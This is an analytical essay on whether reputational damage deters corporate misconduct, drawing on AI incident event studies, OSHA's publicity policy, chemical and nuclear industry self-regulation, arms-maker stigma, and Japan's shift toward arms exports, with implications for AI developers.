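Two incidents in November 2024 show that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of some kinds of harm in its filings but not others. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already disclosed the risk of that general kind of harm. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after.

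Scams fit the pattern only loosely. In 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, a higher share than for system failures but far lower than for harms to society. Many of these incidents involved outsiders misusing a system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Cyberattacks and weapons, which can also harm strangers, were among the best-disclosed risks. Perhaps companies expect lawsuits or new laws over such attacks, or expect their own clients to be among the victims. We can't tell from the filings, because they record what a company chose to warn about, and Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on what each incident cost.

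### Share prices after AI incidents

Direct evidence on AI is newer and more limited. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study, covered 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share values fell, with larger drops at smaller companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. An inaccurate service disappoints the customers who paid for it, so the large effect of accuracy failures fits the idea that counterparties drive the losses. The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret because a safety or privacy failure may harm customers, strangers or both.

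*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, around AI incidents. The average covers only five American companies, so a collapse at one could account for most of it. The affected companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so their other problems may have mattered more than the AI incident. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

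The best-known single case is also hard to interpret. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by AI language applications, reports that a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value in 2023. The error concerned a space telescope and harmed nobody. Investors had reason to worry that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft, and if that worry caused the fall, they were punishing Google for looking slow or clumsy. A manager could just as easily conclude that the next product should come out sooner as that it should be safer.

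In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied what investors feared before anything had gone wrong. They used the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as the news event and looked at non-technology American companies that might adopt AI. They sorted these companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance conduct. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the worst scores had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the fifth with the best scores gained about 1%.

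The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts for the low scorers, but the price of insurance against a crash in those companies' shares rose. In terms of Tomei and colleagues' formula, investors left E(X), the expected return, unchanged and marked the companies down for risk. A similar gap opened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and press reports linked the decision to disputes over safety.

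These results suggest that investors consider how carefully a company handles AI. They are weak evidence about reputation, however, because expected lawsuits and fines could produce the same fall, and Ceccarelli and Wang did not subtract them. Investors also did not stay away from the careless companies for long. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the low scorers and bet against the high scorers returned about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this return as a reward for bearing the risk of a disaster. Judging by the share price, managers had little reason to regret weak safeguards during those two years.

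Two features of AI news complicate any such measurement. The first is that news about one company also moves its rivals' share prices. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, describes bad news at the chipmaker Intel that lifted the shares of its competitor AMD. If a researcher compares Intel with an industry index that includes AMD, AMD's gain raises the index and makes Intel's fall look worse than it was. When an accident lowers share prices across the industry, the same comparison makes the damage look too small, so researchers can miss the shared loss of reputation that Tirole's theory describes.

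Early warnings also complicate these studies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and co-authors (2026) that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may have lowered the price when they read the warning, in which case the loss is real but falls outside the days that researchers examine. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

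### From a fall in price to deterrence

The fall in a company's share price after it is caught in misconduct is an estimate of L, the reputational loss in the previous section's deterrence inequality. It does not show whether managers foresaw the loss or how likely they thought discovery was.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin provide a rough estimate of the chance that a company is caught falsifying its accounts. The number of government actions was about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts. If every restatement concealed misconduct, the chance of being caught would be about 40%, and if only half did, about 80%. Misconduct that never led to a restatement would lower both figures. On discovery, shareholders lost each dollar of inflated value plus another $3.08. Even at a 40% chance of being caught, the expected extra loss is $1.23 for each dollar of temporary gain.

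Shareholders should therefore have wanted honest accounts, yet 585 companies faced charges. One reason may be that managers collect bonuses or sell shares while the price is high, and shareholders bear most of the loss when it falls. Managers at an AI company could face a similar temptation if their pay depends on launching before a rival. The data also leave out companies that considered cheating but decided against it, so they cannot show how many the threat deterred.

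Much of the AI industry has had no share price to study. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the American stock-market regulator. They treat OpenAI and Anthropic as private companies, and link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, turned to public investors only in 2026. Investors in a private company can still react to a scandal by offering less at the next funding round, but that may be months later, when many other things will have changed.

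Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years, but AI incidents are small relative to the rest of their business. Only 8 of Amazon's 150 incidents involved a type of risk it had warned investors about, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that large. A 0.1% fall in the share price of a $3 trillion company is a loss of $3 billion, but no event study could distinguish it from an ordinary day's trading.

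## Field studies of publicity, boycotts and industry self-policing

Share prices measure what investors expect a scandal to cost. Researchers have to study managers' conduct to learn whether fear of scandal improves it, and the best evidence comes from American factories and building sites.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a tiny share of the workplaces it covers. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Each release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, as head of OSHA, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

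Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cut-off for publicising penalties as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Managers could not aim for a penalty just under the cut-off, because OSHA never announced it. Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors later found at other facilities in the same area and industry, whose managers were most likely to see the story.

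Johnson's 2017 working paper of the same title sets out the calculation. Facilities within 5 km of an employer just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than facilities near an employer just below it. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of a release is therefore

0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

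Facilities near the employers just below the cut-off averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a 73% drop. Earlier research found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected site by 28% to 48%.

The improvement lasted at least three years and included the hazards OSHA rates as most dangerous. Serious accidents fell too. OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of several workers at facilities near employers just above the cut-off. Facilities in other industries did not change at any distance, and the effect disappeared when Johnson repeated the test with made-up cut-offs.

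Johnson estimates in the 2020 article that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate in the earlier working paper was at least 40, a deliberately low figure that excluded facilities more than 5 km away. Johnson reports in the 2022 slides that facilities up to 50 km away improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

The figure of 210 partly reflects how little an inspection deters. The law limited OSHA's fines, and employers had little reason to expect a second visit. Johnson leaves open whether publicity would work better than enforcement where inspections are frequent and fines are high.

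### Why employers responded

Employers that OSHA named improved more than employers with almost the same penalty that it did not name. Both groups already knew that OSHA could inspect and fine them, so the difference probably came from the publicity, although the sample was small. Managers do not seem to have read the stories as a warning that OSHA was getting tougher, because they should then have fixed the violations in the news first, and other kinds of violation fell at least as much.

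Johnson found a large effect only where unions were strong. In counties with above-average union presence, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby facilities, but it led to no improvement in other counties. There was also no effect in states that let workers opt out of union dues. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, or could quit. Employers without a union also responded if unions were strong nearby, perhaps to keep a union out. States with weak unions tend to favour employers in other ways as well, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

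Business customers may also have mattered. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations. Company lawyers told the former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about being fined.

But OSHA issued each press release only after it had inspected the employer, recorded violations and set a penalty. It had also inspected and fined the employers just below the cut-off, so the experiment measures how much publicity adds to a formal rule, not what publicity would do alone. Reporters who cover AI companies often have to work from leaks and from what the companies choose to publish, and a company can dispute a leak more easily than an official finding.

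The workers in Johnson's study also had a personal stake, because an unsafe plant could injure them. A misused model would rarely hurt an AI company's engineers first, so their objections depend more on conscience. But skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave factory workers. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that managers pay attention to bad press about others in their industry, since the leading AI developers are few and watch one another closely.

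### The chemical industry after Bhopal

If one company's bad press worries its rivals, they have a reason to police one another. American chemical companies tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters, and made adopting it a condition of membership.

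The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, but they could do so by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

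King and Lenox followed 3,606 American facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility with others of similar size making similar products. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect of companies with more reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong.

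Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

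In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a still less favourable result. They examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for companies having chosen whether to join Responsible Care. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals several years of reductions.

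King and Lenox's explanation applies directly to AI. Overfishing shrinks fishermen's own catch, so an agreement that doesn't protect the fish doesn't help them. Chemical companies, however, were protecting a shared reputation, which pollution damages only if the public notices. Their association could help them by changing public opinion without reducing emissions. A common code also gives careless companies a reason to sign, because it makes them look like careful ones.

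Both studies measured routine emissions. Self-policing may have reduced accidents more, because accidents are very expensive for the company that has them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examines the same programme and puts the industry's accident losses at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Other researchers count the pair's findings on self-policing among the favourable ones. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 all members had to obtain certification from independent auditors, so the pollution results describe the earlier, weaker version of the programme.

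AI companies' voluntary commitments resemble that early version if they list procedures, require no measurable result and let each company grade itself. Testing whether these commitments work would be harder. King and Lenox could check members' behaviour only because the law required factories to publish their emissions, and they point out that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

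### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their motive was much like the chemical companies'. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that INPO served the nuclear industry's self-interest, and warned that the oil industry's reputation depended on its worst performers.

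INPO is much stricter than Responsible Care was. It was inspecting 66 sites every two years, according to *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, Oil & Gas Journal's report on the commission's findings. Staff on loan from other utilities join the inspection teams. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of the institute, list blunt language and numerical grades among the reasons it works. According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington research centre, INPO can respond to a bad report by taking its concerns to the company's board, pressing for new leadership and pushing a plant towards shutting down, and its rating affects the plant's insurance. Some members challenged the institute during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

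INPO keeps its reports confidential, so it does not rely on public shaming. Fear for the industry's reputation brought the utilities together, but INPO disciplines them through their peers, their insurers and the government. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox, who quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

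The nuclear utilities were also fewer than the chemical companies, and regulation limited competition among them, so a utility lost little by helping another. Safety also partly paid for itself. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites an INPO executive who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

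Researchers cannot easily tell how much INPO has contributed to the industry's safety record. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so they cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of the NRC, which oversaw the same plants throughout. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, nevertheless told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

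That arrangement is now under strain. Of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers who have not seen the benefits tend to regard INPO as more red tape. The NRC also plans to cut its inspections, and Nieh has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO worked largely because of the NRC, inspecting less because INPO has succeeded could weaken both.

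Like the nuclear utilities, the leading AI developers are few, and an accident at one could damage the rest, but they compete harder than the utilities do. Good maintenance also keeps a reactor running for more hours in the year, while a safeguard against a rare AI disaster does not increase a model's running time. An AI institute modelled on INPO would need a government agency that could act on its warnings. Its members could not easily penalize one another, since King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far rivals may do so. The institute would also have no power over a developer that declined to join.

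### Boycotts and the attention they need

Customers can penalise a company without an inspector or an institute, but the sociologist Brayden King's 2008 study of boycotts suggests that their effect depends heavily on publicity. According to the summary of King's argument in *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries* (DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei, 2025), companies respond to critics without political power only when the criticism attracts significant attention from others whose support the company needs. A small boycott that frightens lenders or recruits could then achieve more than a large one that nobody outside the movement notices.

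Activists choose their targets, though, and reporters choose which campaigns to cover. If both prefer companies that already seem likely to concede, heavily covered boycotts will succeed more often even if the coverage has no effect. This matters for judging the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, which was widely covered but happened while OpenAI was under several other pressures.

Customers sometimes punish harm to third parties. BP's fuel sales and profit margins fell significantly in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon spill, according to research that Johnson cites in the working paper. The stock-market studies of pollution found almost no reputational penalty on average, but that result can be consistent with penalties for a few widely publicized disasters. Still, a drop lasting weeks is a much smaller loss than the permanent loss of customers in Klein and Leffler's model.

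### Arms makers under attack

Boycotts usually concern something a particular company did. Arms makers also face stigma, and three statistical studies have examined what it does to them.

Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that an arms company was more likely to sell arms assets after the media attacked it. Attacks on its peers had a similar but weaker effect, which was weakest when the peer made a different kind of weapon. Like Johnson's employers, arms makers seem to react to bad press about the companies most similar to them.

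However, a missile factory can keep operating after it is sold, and the new owner may care less about public opinion. The finding shows that publicity can change who makes weapons, but it does not show whether fewer are made. An AI company often has no separate military business to sell, because soldiers and office workers can use the same model. It can instead end a military contract, but a rival may then take it over.

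DesJardine and colleagues asked whether shareholders resist this kind of retreat. Large investors often own stakes in several arms makers. If one company gives up a criticised product, critics may press the others to do the same, so an investor with stakes in all of them can lose overall even if the first company gains. In 2000, for example, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed to stricter safety measures for its handguns. President Clinton hoped that other gunmakers would follow, and rivals feared that they would.

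The researchers followed 151 arms makers with shares traded in the United States. They read thousands of news articles and kept 2,827 that criticised a company for its arms business. After such criticism, investors who already owned shares in a company's peers bought more shares in the company. For each additional major article, the investors of each peer bought about $2.55 million more on average, in companies worth an average of $9.8 billion. Companies in which these investors bought more then did less to move out of arms, as measured by the value of the businesses they bought and sold.

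Index funds, which hold whole markets and cannot easily leave an industry, did nearly all the buying. The buying also followed criticism by politicians and officials much more clearly than criticism by activists, journalists or other critics. DesJardine and colleagues interpret this to mean that investors take criticism more seriously when it comes from people who can change the law.

The pattern does not prove that the investors meant to stop companies from giving in. Index funds buy largely by formula, and other investors may have thought the shares were cheap after bad news. The same funds own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so they could have a similar interest in discouraging any one of these companies from setting a costly standard on military AI. They would have less influence at Anthropic, because its co-founders hold a majority of the votes.

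How much criticism a company attracts depends on what other businesses it has. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies with several lines of business drew less disapproval, because audiences paid less attention to their arms business. Diversified companies also got less credit when opinion was favourable. By the same reasoning, a military contract should attract less criticism at a company known mainly for search or online shopping than at one known only for AI. A company could therefore reduce the damage to its reputation by adding other businesses, without changing its military work.

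Vergne also found that the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed which categories people noticed when they judged arms makers. DesJardine and colleagues ended their data in 2016 because geopolitical developments had changed the nature of media disapproval of the industry. Their estimates, like Durand and Vergne's, describe how arms makers reacted under the conditions of the time, so they cannot show how an AI company would respond to criticism of its military work after a new war or attack, when the public might see the same work as a duty. Japanese and German arms makers have been through such a change, and their histories show more about how a company's restraint changes when public opinion does.

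## Japan's weapons makers, from reluctance to export

In 2014 the Japanese government ended a near-total ban on arms exports that dated from 1976. Over the next nine years, Japanese companies exported only one newly made finished product, a set of radars. This suggests that the ban was not the only thing holding them back, and one possible explanation is that they feared being known as arms dealers. Japan is a good place to test this explanation because the formal rule and the stigma weakened at different times.

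### The rules from 1967 to 2026

Public disapproval of arms exports came before Japan's first rule restricting them. In the mid-1960s the Japanese learned that their companies were supplying American forces in Vietnam and that the University of Tokyo had provided rocket technology to Indonesia and Yugoslavia. Under questioning in parliament in 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō said that Japan would not export arms to communist countries, countries under a United Nations embargo, or countries at war or likely to be. Alexandra Sakaki and Sebastian Maslow tell this history in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's New Arms Export Policies*. According to Pajon (2026), in *Japan's Defense Industry Goes Global*, Satō also wanted to keep the United States from drawing Japan into the Vietnam War.

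In 1976 Takeo Miki's government declared that Japan would also refrain from exporting arms to any other country, and extended the controls to equipment for making weapons, as CSIS's *Japan's Defense Industry Charts an Uncertain Global Path* explains. Later governments made exceptions, mostly for joint projects with the United States.

Shinzo Abe's government replaced the ban in 2014 with case-by-case permission. Companies could take part in joint development with other countries, but could export their own finished equipment only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping. In December 2023 Fumio Kishida's government let companies that made foreign weapons under licence sell them to the licensing country. This allowed Japan to send Patriot interceptor missiles to the United States.

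On April 21, 2026, Sanae Takaichi's government abolished the five non-lethal categories. Companies may now sell warships, missiles and fighter jets to countries that have signed a defence equipment agreement with Japan. CSIS counts 17 such countries and Pajon counts 18. The government still reviews each sale and normally refuses sales to countries at war.

Parliament had never enacted the limits. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology*, the official text of the 2014 policy, traces them to Satō's remarks and a policy guideline from Miki. A cabinet could therefore remove them by its own decision. Under the 2026 rules, parliament learns of a lethal export only after the government has approved it.

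### Companies that kept quiet about their weapons

Japan has no large company that mainly makes arms. Its weapons come from diversified manufacturers, for which defence typically made up less than 10% of sales. Daikin, known for air conditioners, also makes artillery shells, and Mitsubishi Electric makes both fridges and missiles. Pajon writes that companies feared being seen as "merchants of death". In June 2016 the monthly magazine *Sekai* asked on its cover whether the whole country was becoming a merchant of death.

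The best account of this fear in the companies' own words is a March 2023 Reuters article by Kelly and Kaneko, *Japan battles to persuade its big brands to join military buildout*. The reporters asked ten military suppliers for interviews with the managers of their defence units, and only Mitsubishi Electric agreed. Its defence chief, Masahiko Arai, said that other companies "are troubled by reputation risk". An official at another large supplier, speaking anonymously, said that Chinese customers had expressed discomfort when defence came up.

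Refusing an interview is weak evidence, since arms makers also have secrets to keep. But many companies went further and called their military products "special equipment". Daikin did not list its shells on its website, and a woman who had lived near the factory for more than 40 years told the reporters she had never known what it made. Daikin said it disclosed the business in the regular way and denied that reputation was a factor.

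Selling many other products helped the companies stay unnoticed, which fits Vergne's finding that diversified arms makers draw less disapproval. It also gave them more to lose if people did notice, because an offended customer could stop buying their air conditioners. The Chinese customers' discomfort came from Japan's wartime past and its present rivalry with China, so they might well have objected to Japanese weapons without objecting to arms making in general.

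### Why permission produced so few exports

In the only export of a new finished product, Mitsubishi Electric signed a contract in 2020 to sell four air-surveillance radars to the Philippines. The price was about $100 million, according to The Diplomat's *Japan's Defense Industry Is Hindered by Self-Imposed Constraints*. The Japanese government also transferred some patrol aircraft to the Philippines.

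Abe's push for arms exports stalled partly because the 2014 rules were still strict. The Kathmandu Post's *Rattled by Trump, US allies eye Japan's biggest arms opening since WW2* (2026) cites the remaining restrictions, especially on lethal equipment, alongside companies' reluctance to sell abroad. A company that made only machine guns gained almost nothing from the 2014 rules. Stigma can therefore explain only the lack of sales of equipment that companies were free to export, such as radars, transport aircraft and minesweepers.

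Low profits are the main rival explanation. The Diplomat puts Japanese contractors' operating margins on defence below 5%, against 10% or more at large American contractors, and reports that over 100 companies left the business in two decades. Three well-known companies gave practical reasons for leaving:

- Komatsu said in February 2019 that it would stop developing armoured vehicles, and cited slim profit margins. It had also had technical trouble, according to Defense News' *Three companies get shortlisted for Japan armored vehicle competition* (2019). The previous July the government had cancelled one of its vehicles because of problems with the armour.
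- Daicel, a chemical company, announced in 2020 that it would close its unit making ejection systems for pilots, and blamed low profitability.
- Sumitomo Heavy Industries told the defence ministry in 2021 that it would stop making machine guns, because it was difficult to maintain production and train engineers.

None of the companies that left mentioned public disapproval. They may have had reasons not to, since blaming it could have offended the defence ministry, and Komatsu still had vehicles to deliver. But Komatsu's technical trouble was real, and the departures are stronger evidence that defence work was bad business than that it was considered shameful.

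RUSI's *Understanding the Relaxation of Japan's Defence Export Rules* links the low profits to companies having only one permitted buyer, Japan's own military. This helps explain why some companies left the industry, but it is a weaker explanation for why the others did not export, since a company with one barely profitable customer should welcome more. Exporting was also difficult because decades of small orders had made Japanese weapons expensive. By one estimate that Pajon cites, the F-2 fighter cost nearly three times as much per aircraft as a comparable American F-16, once development costs are included. Companies also had little experience of adapting equipment for foreign armies or maintaining it abroad.

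In 2016 Japan lost a competition to build Australia's submarines to a French company. According to CSIS's *Japan's New Defense Export Policy*, the government had pushed companies to bid even though they were cautious and worried about handing over technology, and the loss did lasting damage. The loss may have discouraged later exports, but it cannot explain why the companies had been reluctant to bid.

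Low profits and stigma also reinforce each other. By the deterrence inequality, even a slight fear of stigma is enough to stop a sale that earns little. Mitsubishi Electric had sales of $34 billion in the year before the Reuters interviews, about 4% of them from defence. If its civilian and military sales earned the same margin, losing 0.3% of its civilian sales would have cancelled the profit on a $100 million radar contract. If the radars had earned twice the margin, the loss needed to cancel the profit would have been 0.6%. Higher margins on arms can therefore make companies less responsive to stigma even if nobody changes their opinion of arms makers.

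That calculation makes it plausible that a mild stigma mattered, but doesn't prove it. Mitsubishi Electric doesn't fit the explanation well, because it sells vacuum cleaners to households and should have been among the most fearful companies, yet it was the one that exported. More direct evidence comes from the defence ministry's private meetings with suppliers in 2022 and early 2023. An official involved told Kelly and Kaneko that some companies had complained of low margins, factories that might stand idle after the military build-up, and damage to their public image. Companies bargaining for better terms had good reason to exaggerate the first two complaints and less reason to invent the third. Stigma was probably one cause of their caution, but low profits and inexperience might have kept exports small without it.

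### How the fear faded

In government surveys, the share of Japanese people who wanted to expand the armed forces rose from 29.1% in 2018 to 41.5% in the survey published in 2023. It reached 45.2% in late 2025, according to *Cabinet Office Survey Shows Record High Support for Strengthening Japan's Self-Defense Forces*. In the latest survey, 68.1% named China's military power and activities as a concern, and more than 65% named North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which also preceded Germany's reversal on arms, added to fears that China might attack Taiwan.

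The companies' orders grew because of government spending, not alarm alone. The defence budget rose under Abe from 2013, but much of the increase went on American equipment. In December 2022 Kishida's government adopted a five-year, $315 billion build-up that also gave Japanese factories far more work. Contracts from the defence ministry's central purchasing agency rose from 1.8 trillion yen in the 2021 financial year to 5.6 trillion in 2023. Contracts with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the largest supplier, rose from 460 billion yen to 1.7 trillion, and its share price increased sevenfold between the end of 2022 and May 2025.

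These figures come from *From Decline to Surge* (Ogi and Inoue, 2025), which also examined how the companies' attitudes had changed. Between November 2024 and May 2025, Ogi and Inoue interviewed eleven major defence contractors, as well as industry associations, on condition of anonymity. Shareholders and outside directors had begun to look favourably on defence work, and one company said executives now faced questions about it at every shareholders' meeting. Only a minority of companies still treated the reputational risk of exporting as a primary concern. The change was clearest at companies that earned a large share of their revenue from defence, made highly lethal systems, or sold mainly to governments and other businesses.

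Ogi and Inoue did not put the same questions to the same companies before 2022, so the interviews cannot measure how far attitudes moved. They also want the industry to expand, and managers may have told them what the researchers hoped to hear. Still, the managers' answers contrast sharply with the near-silence Reuters met in 2023. Most of the contractors had also stopped ranking reputation among their main worries about exports at least eleven months before Takaichi's government permitted general sales of lethal weapons.

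Chinese customers, whose discomfort had been a reason for caution in 2023, may also have lost influence. After Takaichi took office in October 2025, relations with China deteriorated sharply and the Chinese government put economic pressure on Japan. Pajon thinks this probably increased public support for Takaichi's defence policy. Foreign disapproval can therefore make defiance popular at home, even if it can also restrain companies that want to keep their foreign customers.

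### What the 2023 law changed

Parliament passed a law in 2023 to support defence manufacturers. It offers money for making production more efficient, securing supplies and improving cybersecurity. It also offers some help with exports. If a company leaves the business and nobody can replace it, the government may buy the factory and hire another company to run it. That protects the country against more departures like Sumitomo Heavy's, but Ogi and Inoue report that by October 2025 the government had not taken over any plants.

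The defence ministry separately changed its profit rules in the same year. It had been adding a standard margin of 7–8% to a contract's estimated cost, but companies often earned less because prices rose before the work was finished. It now sets the margin between 5% and 10%, depending on the company's performance, and adds an allowance for rising costs. The top rate is lower than the 15% that Kelly and Kaneko had reported the government was considering. Some contractors told Ogi and Inoue that their margins had improved, and others said their margins had worsened.

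The volume of orders therefore looks more important than the new margins or the unused power to buy factories. A defence unit that earns a modest return on three times as many orders gets the attention of the company's president, and the fear of losing a few civilian sales matters less. Companies were still slow to invest for the years after 2027, when the build-up plan ends, because most wanted the government to commit to further spending first.

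### A new coalition and two polls

Coalition politics kept the remaining ban on most lethal exports in place after much of the companies' fear had faded. Komeito, a centrist party that shared power with the dominant Liberal Democrats, opposed a more radical change. According to the Ministry of Defense's summary of the new policy, *防衛装備移転三原則・運用指針の見直し* (2026), the two parties had discussed abolishing the five categories since 2022 without reaching a conclusion. Komeito left the coalition in October 2025 and was replaced by the Japan Innovation Party, whose agreement with the Liberal Democrats included an ambitious security programme. Takaichi then won an election by a wide margin, and the export rule changed within about six months of the coalition deal.

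Pajon also sees a large change in public opinion. In 2014, 17% of respondents supported Abe's export policy, while in late 2025 more than 68% supported transfers of defence equipment. If the two figures were comparable, the stigma on exports would have largely disappeared in eleven years.

The 2014 poll and the government's 2025 survey are not comparable. The 2014 poll asked about Abe's decision to relax a ban, and 77% opposed it. The 2025 survey asked about promoting exports as long as companies followed certain rules, such as the official principles on transfers. At the time, those rules still barred the export of most lethal weapons, so people who supported exporting radars but not missiles could answer yes. Even in 2014, results varied between polls. *Two-thirds of public against easing weapons export curbs* (The Japan Times, 2014) reported that just over a quarter of respondents to a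 telephone survey that February supported looser controls.

Jiji Press' *48 Pct of Japanese Oppose Exporting Lethal Weapons* (2026) gives a better comparison, because the news agency asked about lethal weapons both times:

| Jiji survey | Support lethal exports | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 16.5% | 60.4% |
| March 2026 | 27.0% | 48.2% |

Support rose by about ten points in two and a half years, a substantial change but much smaller than a rise from 17% to 68%. Supporters of Takaichi's party were almost evenly divided in March, with 39.2% in favour and 37.2% against.

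After the government changed the rule, three other polls found majorities against the change. Malay Mail (2026) reported 55% opposition in a Nikkei poll. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported 52% in a survey by the public broadcaster NHK and 57.2% in one by Kyodo News. Their questions differed in wording from Jiji's, so the results do not show that opposition grew after April.

The opposition had little effect on the companies. Protesters rallied in Tokyo before and after the decision, but Pajon found no large-scale public campaign against it. Consumers buy little from a company like Mitsubishi Heavy, which makes gas turbines and warships, so a boycott would barely affect it. Voters had also just given Takaichi a large majority.

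### The frigate sale and what followed

Japan's biggest arms export came before the ban on most lethal exports ended. In August 2025 the Australian government chose an upgraded version of Japan's Mogami-class frigate, and on April 18, 2026 it signed a contract for the first three of a planned eleven. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries will build those three in Japan, and the other eight are due to be built in Australia. The Japanese government had cleared the project as joint development, which the 2014 rules already allowed (National Security Secretariat of Japan, *防衛装備移転について*, 2025).

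Japan's sale of frigates to Australia shows that companies could export more under the old rules than the record before 2023 suggests, but the sale needed heavy government involvement. CSIS judges that Japanese industry would almost certainly have stayed out of the competition without a push from the defence ministry. Industry had also needed a push to bid for the submarine contract that Japan lost in 2016. CSIS argues that the frigate sale and a fighter jet that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy then helped make large arms sales seem normal to the public and to industry, and increased pressure for the wider change in April.

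Few companies have rushed to use their new freedom to export. Mitsubishi Electric told the AFP news agency in May 2026 that it expected no "significant immediate impact" on its business, and the engine maker IHI did not expect an immediate acceleration either. This is weak evidence that the stigma has survived, because Mitsubishi Heavy has a four-year backlog of orders and contractors across the industry are short of workers and factory space. Exports could stay low for several years even if no company fears for its reputation.

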